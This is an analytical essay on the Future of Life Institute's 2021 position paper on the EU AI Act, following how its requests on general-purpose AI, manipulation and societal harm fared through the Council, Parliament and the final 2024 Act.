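# The Future of Life Institute's 2021 position paper on the EU AI Act

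## The draft law and what FLI asked for

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few practices, sets conditions that some AI systems must meet before they go on sale, and leaves most of the rest alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021 as COM(2021) 206 (the 2021 draft). The EU adopted a much altered version in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the final Act). In between, companies, governments and campaigners tried to change the text. One of the campaigners was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It answered the Commission's public consultation with the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021 (the 2021 paper).

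### How the 2021 draft sorted AI systems

The Commission based its draft on European product law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) show in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that much of the wording comes from a 2008 EU decision that serves as a template for product-safety rules. Under such rules, a manufacturer checks a product against set requirements, declares that it complies, and may then sell it anywhere in the Union. National market surveillance authorities check for violations. Most duties in the draft fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Lighter duties fell on the "user", a firm or public body that uses the system in its work. The final Act calls this party the deployer.

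*The European Commission’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an issue brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), explains why AI needed rules of its own. People affected by an AI system often don't know how it produces its outputs, so they can hardly foresee the risks they face.

The duties increased with the risk, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius divide into four levels. The highest level consisted of four prohibited practices. The first two were using subliminal techniques, which manipulate people through stimuli they cannot consciously perceive, and manipulating people by exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability. Both bans applied only where physical or psychological harm was at least likely. The third prohibited practice was social scoring, in which a public authority rates people's trustworthiness and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting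 or out of proportion to what they did. The fourth was police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification (chiefly live facial recognition) in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing child.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that these bans would have much effect. The social scoring ban did not cover private companies, although being cut off by a transport or telecommunications firm can do as much harm as being cut off by the state. Under the ban, the vendor of a scoring system could also blame the authority for a bad outcome, and the authority could reply that the score had not determined it.

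The second level, high-risk systems, took up most of the draft. A system could land there by two routes. It might be a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU law already demanded an outside check, such as a medical device or a lift. Or it might have a use that appeared in Annex III, a list that the Commission divided into eight areas:

- biometric identification and categorisation of people
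- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity
- education and vocational training, including admissions and the assessment of students
- employment, from screening job applicants to monitoring and dismissing workers
- access to essential services, such as welfare benefits, credit and emergency response
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
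- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The last area was narrower than its title because the Commission listed only one use under it, helping judges research and interpret facts and law. AI in election campaigns was therefore not classed as high-risk.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider would have to run a risk-management process, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, give users proper instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most Annex III systems, the provider would also carry out its own conformity assessment, the formal check before sale.

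For the next level down, the draft required transparency. People had to be told when they were talking to a chatbot, or when a system was reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits, and anyone who made a deepfake had to label it. For all other AI, the Commission only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

### Intended purpose

Under Annex III, whether a system counted as high-risk depended on what the Commission called its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Annex III lists uses and hardly ever techniques, so the same software could be high-risk when one company sold it for grading exams and free of nearly all duties when another sold it for something else. In *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, Eryk (2021) gave FLI's example of an AI that assesses students' performance. The rules would cover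 that task, but not the same AI when it made biased recommendations in educational materials.

There are good reasons to regulate AI systems by their intended purpose. Nobody can judge whether a system is accurate enough, or whether its training data are suitable, without knowing what it is for. A face-matching program that is wrong once in a thousand times is good enough for sorting holiday photographs but alarming at a police checkpoint. Product law has long taken this approach, and EU rules also classify medical devices by the manufacturer's stated purpose. A law that imposed duties on a technique regardless of its use would burden many harmless uses along with the dangerous ones.

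The problem is that the provider writes the description. The draft did require providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when managing risks. This meant use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. But foreseeable misuse could not make a system high-risk in the first place. The scheme was least suited to systems with no particular purpose.

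The idea had already appeared in the Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, a discussion document from February 2020, which proposed to call an application high-risk only if both the sector and the manner of use made significant risks likely. According to *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023), the White Paper dealt with only one subtype of the automated systems then spreading, so the draft was already out of step with the technology when it appeared. The timing supports this, since OpenAI presented GPT-3 a few months after the White Paper and almost a year before the draft. GPT-3 was a language model that could write, translate, summarise and answer questions without having been built for any one of these tasks.

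### From proposal to law

Only the Commission can propose EU laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then amend and adopt them, partly in closed negotiations. The Commission first took public feedback from 304 parties, according to *Proposals for the AI regulatory sandbox in Spain*. The Council settled its position in December 2022. Parliament's two lead committees voted in May 2023 (Jones, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, 2023), and the full Parliament voted in June. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement at the end of that year, and the final Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Under the Act as adopted, some provisions apply from 2 February or 2 August 2025, most from 2 August 2026, and the last from 2 August 2027 (*AI and the Law*, 2025).

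### FLI and its Brussels office

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded FLI in 2014 with four others, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. FLI first became known in AI policy for the Asilomar principles, 23 short statements on research, ethics and long-term risk from a 2017 conference in California. The principles have more than 5,700 signatories, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a donation to FLI that the same profile values at $665.8 million.

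In 2020, before there was a draft of the Act, FLI sent the Commission feedback on its White Paper. It later published an open letter from some of Europe's leading AI researchers. According to FLI's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, the institute developed its position on the Act in close consultation with researchers and think tanks such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that works on keeping AI systems under human control.

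FLI opened its Brussels office in 2021 with two people. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, led the advocacy, and Risto Uuk, the policy researcher, had earlier done research on trustworthy AI for the Commission. They introduced themselves on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2022, while looking for a third colleague. By then they had approached Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands, France and a few other member states. They gave FLI's two European priorities as reducing "the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" and regulating lethal autonomous weapons. The *About us* page of FLI's public website about the AI Act has the same second priority, but the first has become "the beneficial development of artificial intelligence". The two wordings are compatible, but a reader would guess only from the forum version that FLI worries about human extinction.

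Much of the office's work was providing information. The website has the text of the Act and a tool for checking one's obligations under it. Uuk also runs a newsletter on the Act with more than 50,000 subscribers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risto Uuk* page. Both are useful even to people with no interest in FLI's own views, and they presumably helped FLI be heard as a newcomer.

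FLI also lobbied directly. On 21 March 2022, Tegmark addressed a hearing of the European Parliament by video link, FLI's first appearance there. According to Jones (2022) in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, he asked that general-purpose AI systems, which can do many different tasks, meet the draft's Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In May, France, which then chaired the Council, proposed bringing such systems under the Act. Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, announced this as French backing for a major FLI position. Tegmark's Article 15 request was part of FLI's 2022 campaign, not of the August 2021 paper.

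Critics often complain that groups like FLI draw attention away from the harm AI does now by talking about future catastrophe. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes this complaint about the industry. It cites the open letter FLI organised in March 2023 calling for a moratorium on new language models, which the executives who backed it ignored, at a time when politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, likewise objects to the growing influence that fears of a rogue superintelligence have on decision-makers. The complaint may have some merit against the 2023 letter, but it is weak against the 2021 paper, in which FLI argued from two existing problems, a language model's bias against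 Muslims and the micro-targeting of voters.

### The 2021 paper

FLI sorted its proposals into three groups: accounting for the full risks of AI, including future ones; protecting fundamental rights; and boosting AI innovation in Europe. The third aim need not conflict with the paper's call for stricter law. *Brakel2021FLIPosition*, a reader's note from a Utrecht collection on AI and digital ethics, contrasts FLI's position with that of large American technology companies, which tend to treat regulation and innovation as opposed.

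In its newsletter FLI counted ten recommendations, built on the Asilomar principles, and gave first place to those on manipulation, social impact and complete risk assessment. Together with *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, a second note from the Utrecht collection, these sources show FLI's requests to have included the following:

- **All uses:** the law should require a risk assessment of every intended use of a system, and of its foreseeable misuses, instead of a few stated purposes.
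- **Society:** providers should consider the effects of their systems on society, even where the harm to each individual is negligible.
- **Manipulation:** the EU should ban all AI manipulation that damages fundamental rights or seriously distorts people's decisions, and should lower the threshold for "subliminal manipulation" so that it takes in addictive advertising technology.
- **Professional standards:** AI that does the high-risk work of doctors, lawyers or financial advisers should meet the standards of those professions.
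- **Redress:** people whom an AI system's results affect should have a right to take legal action.
- **Whistleblowers:** developers should have a dedicated channel to a supervisory authority when their company's own channels are not enough, and the protection of EU whistleblower law.
- **Updating:** the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a new body of national regulators, should have a stronger hand in changing the law, with help from a group of experts.
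- **Sandboxes:** regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new services without fear of penalties, should span all of Europe, with an online portal, and should admit small firms from outside the Union.

Two of these requests, on sandboxes and on updating the Act, built on provisions in the Commission's 2021 draft. The draft provided for sandboxes and an advisory Board. It also let the Commission add uses to Annex III by delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. FLI asked for more ambitious sandboxes and for a Board with the power to change the Act. The draft gave no right of complaint to the people about whom AI systems make decisions, so FLI's request on redress had no existing provision to build on.

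The paper is short, and FLI mostly described the general changes it wanted without drafting legal text. *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct* describes most of the recommendations as well considered but calls for more practical explanation, especially of how a provider should assess indirect harm to society. Brevity is normal in a consultation response, and a small new office may have been wise to leave the drafting to others. But the lack of detail makes the paper's influence harder to measure, because it is easy to count a general request as granted.

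## Systems with many uses: from intended purpose to general-purpose AI

FLI's request that the law look at every use of an AI system rested on a short argument in the 2021 paper:

1. One system can have many uses, and future systems will have more.
2. The 2021 draft judged a system only by the use its provider stated.
3. A flaw in the system can reach all of its uses.
4. The law should therefore make providers assess every intended use and every foreseeable misuse.

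FLI cited GPT-3 to show that flaws in a general-purpose system spread to its uses. According to the *Literature note on Future of Life*, the paper said the model often linked Muslims to shooting, bombs and murder. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported a test of the same bias in which Stanford researchers gave GPT-3 the opening of a joke, "Two Muslims walked into a". The model continued with something violent in two thirds of cases, and did so far less often when the joke was about Christians, Sikhs or Jews. Because the test measured free writing, it is a good reason to check other uses but doesn't prove that they are all affected. A firm that uses GPT-3 to sort invoices, for example, might never encounter the bias.

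Eryk's student-grading example shows where the gap lay. A company selling a language model to schools for grading essays would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, because Annex III listed the assessment of students. Annex III did not list recommending reading for history lessons, so another company selling the same model for that purpose would have had almost no duties, even if the texts the model recommended portrayed Muslims as violent. The gap would have been smaller for a single product with both functions. If the provider declared both, the grading would have made the whole product high-risk. If it declared only grading, it would still have had to consider other uses it could foresee.

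FLI's conclusion would be hard to put into practice, since nobody can list all the uses of a language model. Around the end of 2021, FLI shifted towards a more workable request, telling Science|Business that the law should address general qualities of a system, such as whether it is biased or can signal uncertainty about an answer. It also wanted the Act to class foundation models, large models that others adapt to many tasks, as high-risk from the start.

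The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began to use the term "general purpose" at about the same time. In its 2021 paper, FLI warned of systems "even more generalised than GPT-3" but did not use the term, and neither did the newsletter summary of September 2021. Jared Brown, FLI's director of US and international policy, used it in the Science|Business article, which appeared after the Council had put the term into a draft that November. FLI had therefore adopted the term before its 2022 papers, and probably took it from the Council.

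### The case for regulating only uses

The Commission did not think the draft had a gap. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, quotes Council minutes in which the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". Schyns wrote the report for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, and drew on documents the group obtained through freedom-of-information requests. A Commission spokesman told Science|Business that once a system counted as high-risk, its underlying technology would also face strict scrutiny. He also noted that the Commission could add new uses to the high-risk list.

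Google and Microsoft took the same view in 2022. In a paper that Schyns obtained, Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that their developers would find the draft's rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency difficult or impossible to meet. Google said the companies that adapted a model for a risky task should comply instead. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, arguing that nobody could meet the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose. The US government raised similar objections in an informal paper that September.

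The companies had an obvious interest in this argument, but product law rests on the same idea. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who studies foundation models and had warned of their flaws, also defended the Commission's approach in comments to Science|Business. He thought a particular self-driving car was far easier to assess than a foundation model in the abstract, because researchers did not yet know how to evaluate such models.

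In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), the Future of Life Institute argued that someone must be accountable for the model, and that the small firms using it cannot be. It took much of this reasoning from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. If a small European firm builds a recruitment tool on an American model, the firm must meet the high-risk requirements, but it did not choose the training data and may have no means of repairing the model. Even if the developer helps, the firm remains responsible for any damage and has no good way to seek redress from the developer, so it may give up on the product.

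Some representatives of small firms agreed. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some firms in its network to sign a letter against the general-purpose rules. The alliance advised the firms not to sign because it saw no benefit for them. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed the letter and argued that the rules would also apply to many European start-ups.

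Google and Microsoft had a good case against applying the whole high-risk chapter to a model with no fixed use. Their case was much weaker against duties that only the developer can fulfil, such as documenting the training data, testing the model and protecting it from attack. The disagreement over the following two years was largely about which duties to place on the developer.

### From exclusion to two tiers

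Slovenia chaired the Council in the second half of 2021 and circulated the first text on general-purpose AI on 29 November. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), the new Article 52a would keep general-purpose systems outside the Act unless someone combined them with a high-risk application. The reason given in the accompanying recital was that such systems had no intended purpose as the Act used the term. Brown called this a potential loophole, because a developer could avoid the law by declaring no purpose.

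FLI answered in March 2022 with legal text of its own. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) proposed three articles:

- **Article 4a** would make providers of general-purpose systems comply with the draft's Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and with the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, inform downstream firms, look regularly for new risks and register their systems in an EU database.
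- **Article 4b** would require a conformity assessment before sale, with the involvement of a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved to check products.
- **Article 4c** would treat the original developer as the provider, and would add any company that turned the system to a high-risk use.

The Council influenced FLI's definition, which closely follows the Slovenian presidency's wording from about four months earlier. The Slovenian recital described systems "able to perform generally applicable functions" and gave as examples image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation. FLI used the same phrase and examples, in the same order, and added that such a system can have "multiple intended and unintended purposes". FLI's paper of May 2022 also credits the Slovenian presidency with introducing the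 article on general-purpose systems.

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach on 13 May. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the new text deleted Article 52a and brought into scope general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems", subject to some of the duties. The new articles were numbered 4a to 4c, like FLI's, but this is weak evidence of copying, because FLI reported that month that France was considering moving the Slovenian article to 4a and that committees in Parliament had suggested amendments there. The presidency's covering note (Council of the EU, 2022) traces the new recital to the Slovenian one.

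France wanted providers to carry out the conformity assessment themselves, while FLI wanted an outside body to do it. Article 4c of the French text of June 2022 exempted providers that excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had sufficient reason to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this condition would discourage companies from looking for misuse, because those that looked would find reasons to expect it and lose the exemption. It proposed exempting companies that regularly assessed misuse and took reasonable measures against it. FLI later asked lawmakers to delete the exemption, because large companies could escape their duties by adding a sentence to the manual. OpenAI was right about the incentive, but its proposal would have left developers to judge their own precautions.

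The Council's position of December 2022 kept general-purpose systems in the Act but postponed the details. The Commission would first consult and assess the impact, then adapt the requirements in an implementing act. Schyns expected this process to take at least a year and a half. The definition, which AlgorithmWatch quotes, now covered systems "intended by the provider" to perform generally applicable functions and did not include FLI's proposed addition about unintended purposes.

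OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days before. The Council's drafts show that work on general-purpose rules had begun a year earlier, but *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* dates EU legislators' decision to add these rules to after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT made the issue much more prominent, particularly in Parliament. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators.

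Parliament's party groups disagreed widely in 2022. Schyns found that the Greens and the Left wanted to class any system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The liberal Renew group wanted the original developers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In March 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the two members leading the work proposed classing systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. The conservative Axel Voss objected that this would catch many harmless activities. In June Parliament settled on a separate Article 28b with duties for foundation models, including technical documentation of their capabilities, limits and foreseeable risks.

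FLI welcomed Article 28b but thought it too narrow. In July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) argued in *FLI Position Paper* that the duties should cover all general-purpose systems. By their reading, Parliament's text counted GPT-4 as a foundation model because other companies built on it, but not Anthropic's Claude, which they believed was sold only as a finished product. Developers might then stop European firms from building on their models to avoid the rules. The paper repeated the 2022 request for outside assessment and added one for "know your customer" checks. Developers would ask business customers how they planned to use a model, check later whether they had kept to those plans, and restrict access if they found a risk.

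Industry had far more access to lawmakers than groups like FLI. By mid-January 2023, members of Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI with 551 lobbyists. Schyns counted 28 meetings with Google, the most of any organisation, and found that companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of the total. FLI was not in the top ten. Most members did not have to report their meetings, so the real numbers were probably higher.

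In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy proposed exempting foundation models from binding rules and relying instead on codes of conduct and model cards, short documents in which a developer describes a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) suggested that the three governments wanted to protect two European developers, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, appealed to the Act's risk-based approach, much as Google had.

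Supporters of the exemption for general-purpose AI compared a model to a hammer, whose maker cannot stop anyone from hitting people with it. FLI replied that companies charge for access to models and treat them as products, and that a model, unlike a hammer, can give instructions for making weapons. It also argued that application developers can reduce errors but cannot undo biased training data, and that companies can leave codes of conduct, as X (formerly Twitter) left the EU's code on disinformation.

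The December deal kept binding rules, applying a few to every general-purpose model and most only to the most capable ones. It treated models separately from the systems that companies build on them. A presidency note from the Council of the EU had proposed that a new AI Office oversee general-purpose models centrally. National authorities would continue to supervise AI systems.

### Articles 51 to 55

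The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The definition applies regardless of how the provider markets the model, which in Claude's case removes the incentive that worried FLI.

Under Article 53, the provider of any such model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, tell downstream firms what they need to know about the model's abilities and limits, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, with a similar exception for open-source models.

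The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products that depend on the model, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

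Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when the provider used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train the model. The Commission can change this number. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject this argument.

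Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

A computing threshold is practical because a company can calculate how much computation it will use before training ends, without any agreement on what makes a model dangerous. But a better training method can produce a stronger model with the same amount of computation. The threshold also excludes GPT-3, the model FLI used in its argument, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. If a company released GPT-3 today, it would have to document how it looks for bias, where applicable, but Articles 51 to 55 would not require it to correct the model's bias against Muslims.

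The result for the education example is also mixed. Annex III now covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when schools use the results to steer a pupil's learning. A program that chooses reading based on a pupil's marks could therefore be high-risk, while one that only recommends history books would probably still be outside the list.

The table compares the final Act with what FLI asked for in 2022 and 2023.

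| FLI's request | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Outside conformity assessment before sale | No such assessment for models |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for all general-purpose systems | Cybersecurity duty only for models with systemic risk |
| Assessment of foreseeable misuse | Only as part of assessing systemic risk |
| Information for downstream firms | Yes, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
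| Registration in an EU database | No, but the Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk |
| "Know your customer" checks | No |
| No exemption for providers that rule out high-risk uses | Mostly granted |

Article 25, on responsibilities along the supply chain, does not fully grant the last request. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must help it comply. But if the original provider has clearly ruled out such a change, it need not help or hand over its documentation. The small recruitment firm in FLI's argument could therefore still be left without either, although it would receive the basic information about the model that Article 53 guarantees.

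### The Code of Practice and enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. On 10 July, the Commission had published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Those that refuse have the same legal duties and must show compliance in another way. FLI's 2023 complaint that companies can ignore codes of conduct is therefore weaker for this code.

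Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, argues that large technology companies had structural advantages in the drafting of the code and obtained a much weaker one. Meta refused to sign, as it had threatened. Google, which had also expressed doubts, signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

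That chapter contains the commitment closest to the outside assessment FLI wanted. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless a model is similarly safe to one already tested or they cannot find qualified evaluators. This is useful but much weaker than FLI's Article 4b, because the developer chooses the evaluator and a bad result does not automatically keep the model off the market, whereas a notified body can refuse a certificate.

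The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and under Article 101 it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In spring 2026 it consulted on detailed procedures for these evaluations and fines, and Uuk (2026) responded for FLI in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

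## Manipulation and harm to society

The 2021 draft banned manipulative AI only under narrow conditions. Article 5(1)(a) applied to a system that met all of these:

- **Technique:** it used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness".
- **Distortion:** it did so "in order to materially distort a person's behaviour".
- **Harm:** the changed behaviour caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm to that person or someone else.

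Article 5(1)(b) applied to systems that exploited a group's weaknesses due to age or disability. It had the same conditions on distortion and harm, but none on technique.

In 2021, FLI went much further, asking for a ban on any AI manipulation that harms fundamental rights or seriously distorts decisions. According to Eryk, FLI partly blamed addictive advertising technology for misinformation, extremism and, arguably, poor mental health.

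The draft's ban also left out harm that is large for society but negligible for each person. *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct* gives the example of micro-targeting voters, in which a campaign uses personal data to choose a message for each person. If a campaign sent such messages to two million people and changed one vote in a hundred, those 20,000 votes could decide a close election. But no voter would have suffered physical or psychological harm, so the draft's ban would not apply.

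The following month, Smuha (2021) analysed this problem more fully in *Beyond the Individual*. She distinguished harm to individuals, to groups and to society, and argued that harm to society cannot be reduced to the other two. The distinction matters in court because EU law relies mostly on injured individuals to challenge harmful uses of AI. Smuha points out that people who have lost nothing measurable may have no grounds to sue, however much the public has lost. The Utrecht note *smuha2021 societal harm* quotes her criticism that the Commission had worded the manipulation ban to require individual harm. FLI cited her article in both of its 2022 papers on manipulation.

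### Why "subliminal" covers so little

Uuk developed the argument in the Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (January 2022). The draft Act did not define "subliminal", and Uuk put the limit at exposures under 50 milliseconds. AI mostly influences people through things they can see or hear, so the ban would miss most manipulation. Uuk's examples include a website that advertises a free subscription and then renews it automatically, and a gig-work company that urges drivers to keep working after their shift. Google and Facebook had also complained that "subliminal" was unclear, though this does not mean they wanted a wider ban.

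Uuk recommended deleting the word "subliminal" and adding societal harm to the list of harms. To keep the second change manageable, he suggested that lawmakers could count only harm to democracy, the rule of law and equality, which are among the EU's founding values. Alternatively, they could borrow the concept of systemic risk from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and apply it to very large platforms. The first option suited FLI's purposes better. In March, FLI criticised the Digital Services Act because its protections against societal harm covered only the largest platforms.

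FLI's main example of societal harm was Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters. Both 2022 papers cite the firm, and the March paper refers to its micro-targeting in the Brexit referendum. But Britain's Information Commissioner had concluded in October 2020 that the firm took no part in the referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries. This weakens the example but not the argument, which requires only that small effects on many voters can add up.

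Uuk described an advert for Coca-Cola to show how little the word "subliminal" covered. Sensors record when a person last filled their water bottle, an AI system infers that the person is thirsty, and the advert appears at that moment. The advert is not subliminal because the person can see it, even though they may not know why it appeared.

Deleting "subliminal" would not have made this advert illegal, however. One soft drink does no physical or psychological harm and does not damage democracy, so the advert would have remained lawful under FLI's January proposal. FLI's case is stronger if the system detects that a recovering alcoholic is craving a drink and shows them an advert for whisky. Harm is then likely, but the draft would still have allowed the advert because the person can see it, unless a court treated alcoholism as a disability under Article 5(1)(b). FLI's January proposal would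 probably have banned it.

### The wording of March 2022

In March, the Future of Life Institute drafted legal text for its request. Its version of Article 5(1)(a) would ban any AI system that "significantly materially distorts a person's behaviour" or that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to a person or to "society at large". The ban would apply regardless of the technique used, and either distortion or harm would be sufficient grounds.

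An app that coaches people to stop smoking changes their behaviour a great deal and harms nobody, so its legality would have depended on the word "distorts". In EU consumer law, to "materially distort" behaviour means to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and an honest app would have been legal under that definition. But FLI did not define the term, and a strict regulator could have treated any large change in behaviour as distortion. An app that relied on hidden tricks would have been illegal even if it helped its users live longer. This is defensible if manipulation is wrong in itself, and Uuk's paper treats violating people's autonomy as a separate wrong from harming them. The thirst advert would probably have remained legal, because choosing cola over water is hardly a significant distortion.

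The bigger problem was that FLI's wording would have banned outright any system likely to cause significant harm, even if it did not distort anyone's behaviour. Diagnostic software that often misses tumours could have fallen under this ban. The draft Act treated such software as high-risk, so a provider that met the requirements could sell it.

FLI almost certainly did not intend this. The explanation below its text recommended prohibiting "AI manipulation that causes significant harm", and its version of Article 5(1)(b) required both distortion and harm. FLI could have avoided the problem by keeping the draft's phrase "in a manner that causes". Its Article 5(1)(b) was also broad because it covered any vulnerability of a specific group, not only those due to age or disability.

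### Intent and existing law

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) wanted to delete the draft's phrase "in order to" because it suggested that a regulator would have to prove intent. FLI welcomed Axel Voss's addition of the word "significant" as a protection against overreach, but opposed a proposal to write "with the objective to" into the ban. It said companies arguably never use AI with the aim of distorting behaviour or causing harm, so a test of objectives could make the ban meaningless. As evidence, it cited internal Facebook research from 2018 that attributed 64% of the times people joined extremist groups to automated recommendations.

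Fraudsters deliberately use AI to distort people's decisions, so "never" goes too far. The Facebook example is still a good argument against requiring intent. Facebook did not design its recommendations to recruit extremists, so a ban that required intent would not have covered that result.

The Commission had already answered the complaint that its ban was narrow, writing in the memorandum accompanying the draft that data protection, consumer protection and digital services law could cover other manipulation of adults. The Center for Data Innovation's *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* (2022) questioned whether the EU needed even the subliminal ban. The EU had already prohibited subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising, and the Digital Services Act regulated "dark patterns", interface designs that impair people's ability to choose freely.

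This is a good answer for the thirst advert, because EU consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices even when the harm is small, and data protection law limits what a company may do with the sensor data. But consumer law does not protect people as voters. FLI added that the EU's planned law on political advertising would not cover other harm to society, such as damage to the rule of law when police or courts use AI.

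### Article 5 as adopted

Parliament's co-rapporteur Dragoş Tudorache had backed a wider ban, and in June 2023 Parliament voted to extend the ban on subliminal techniques to manipulative and deceptive ones. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes the amendment, and most of the amendment's wording survived in the final Act. The table compares the three versions.

| Condition | 2021 draft | FLI, March 2022 | Final Act |
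|---|---|---|---|
| Technique, in (a) | Subliminal | None required | Subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive |
| Intent, in (a) | "in order to" | Not required | "the objective, or the effect" |
| Distortion, in (a) | Material | Significant and material, and enough for a ban by itself | Material, by appreciably impairing an informed decision |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Any significant harm | Any significant harm |
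| Who suffers it, in (a) | A person | A person or society at large | A person or group of persons |
| Vulnerability, in (b) | Age, physical or mental disability | Any, within a specific group | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |

The final AI Act includes much of what FLI asked for. The ban is no longer limited to subliminal techniques, it can apply because of a technique's effect even without an objective, and it counts financial loss as harm. The whisky advert would probably be illegal. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* credits Parliament with adding the new techniques, economic harm and people's socio-economic situation. The effect test may not have come from Parliament, because it was already in a version of the text that still banned only subliminal techniques.

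FLI did not get a ban on all serious manipulation, because the final Act requires that significant harm follow. This threshold is higher than in the draft, under which any psychological harm would have been enough, but FLI had supported the word "significant". FLI also failed to get harm to society included in the ban. Recital 5, an introductory paragraph of the final Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lists "societal" harm among the dangers of AI, but a recital cannot add a new ground to a prohibition. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "society as a whole", but it concerns only general-purpose models.

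### How the Commission reads the ban

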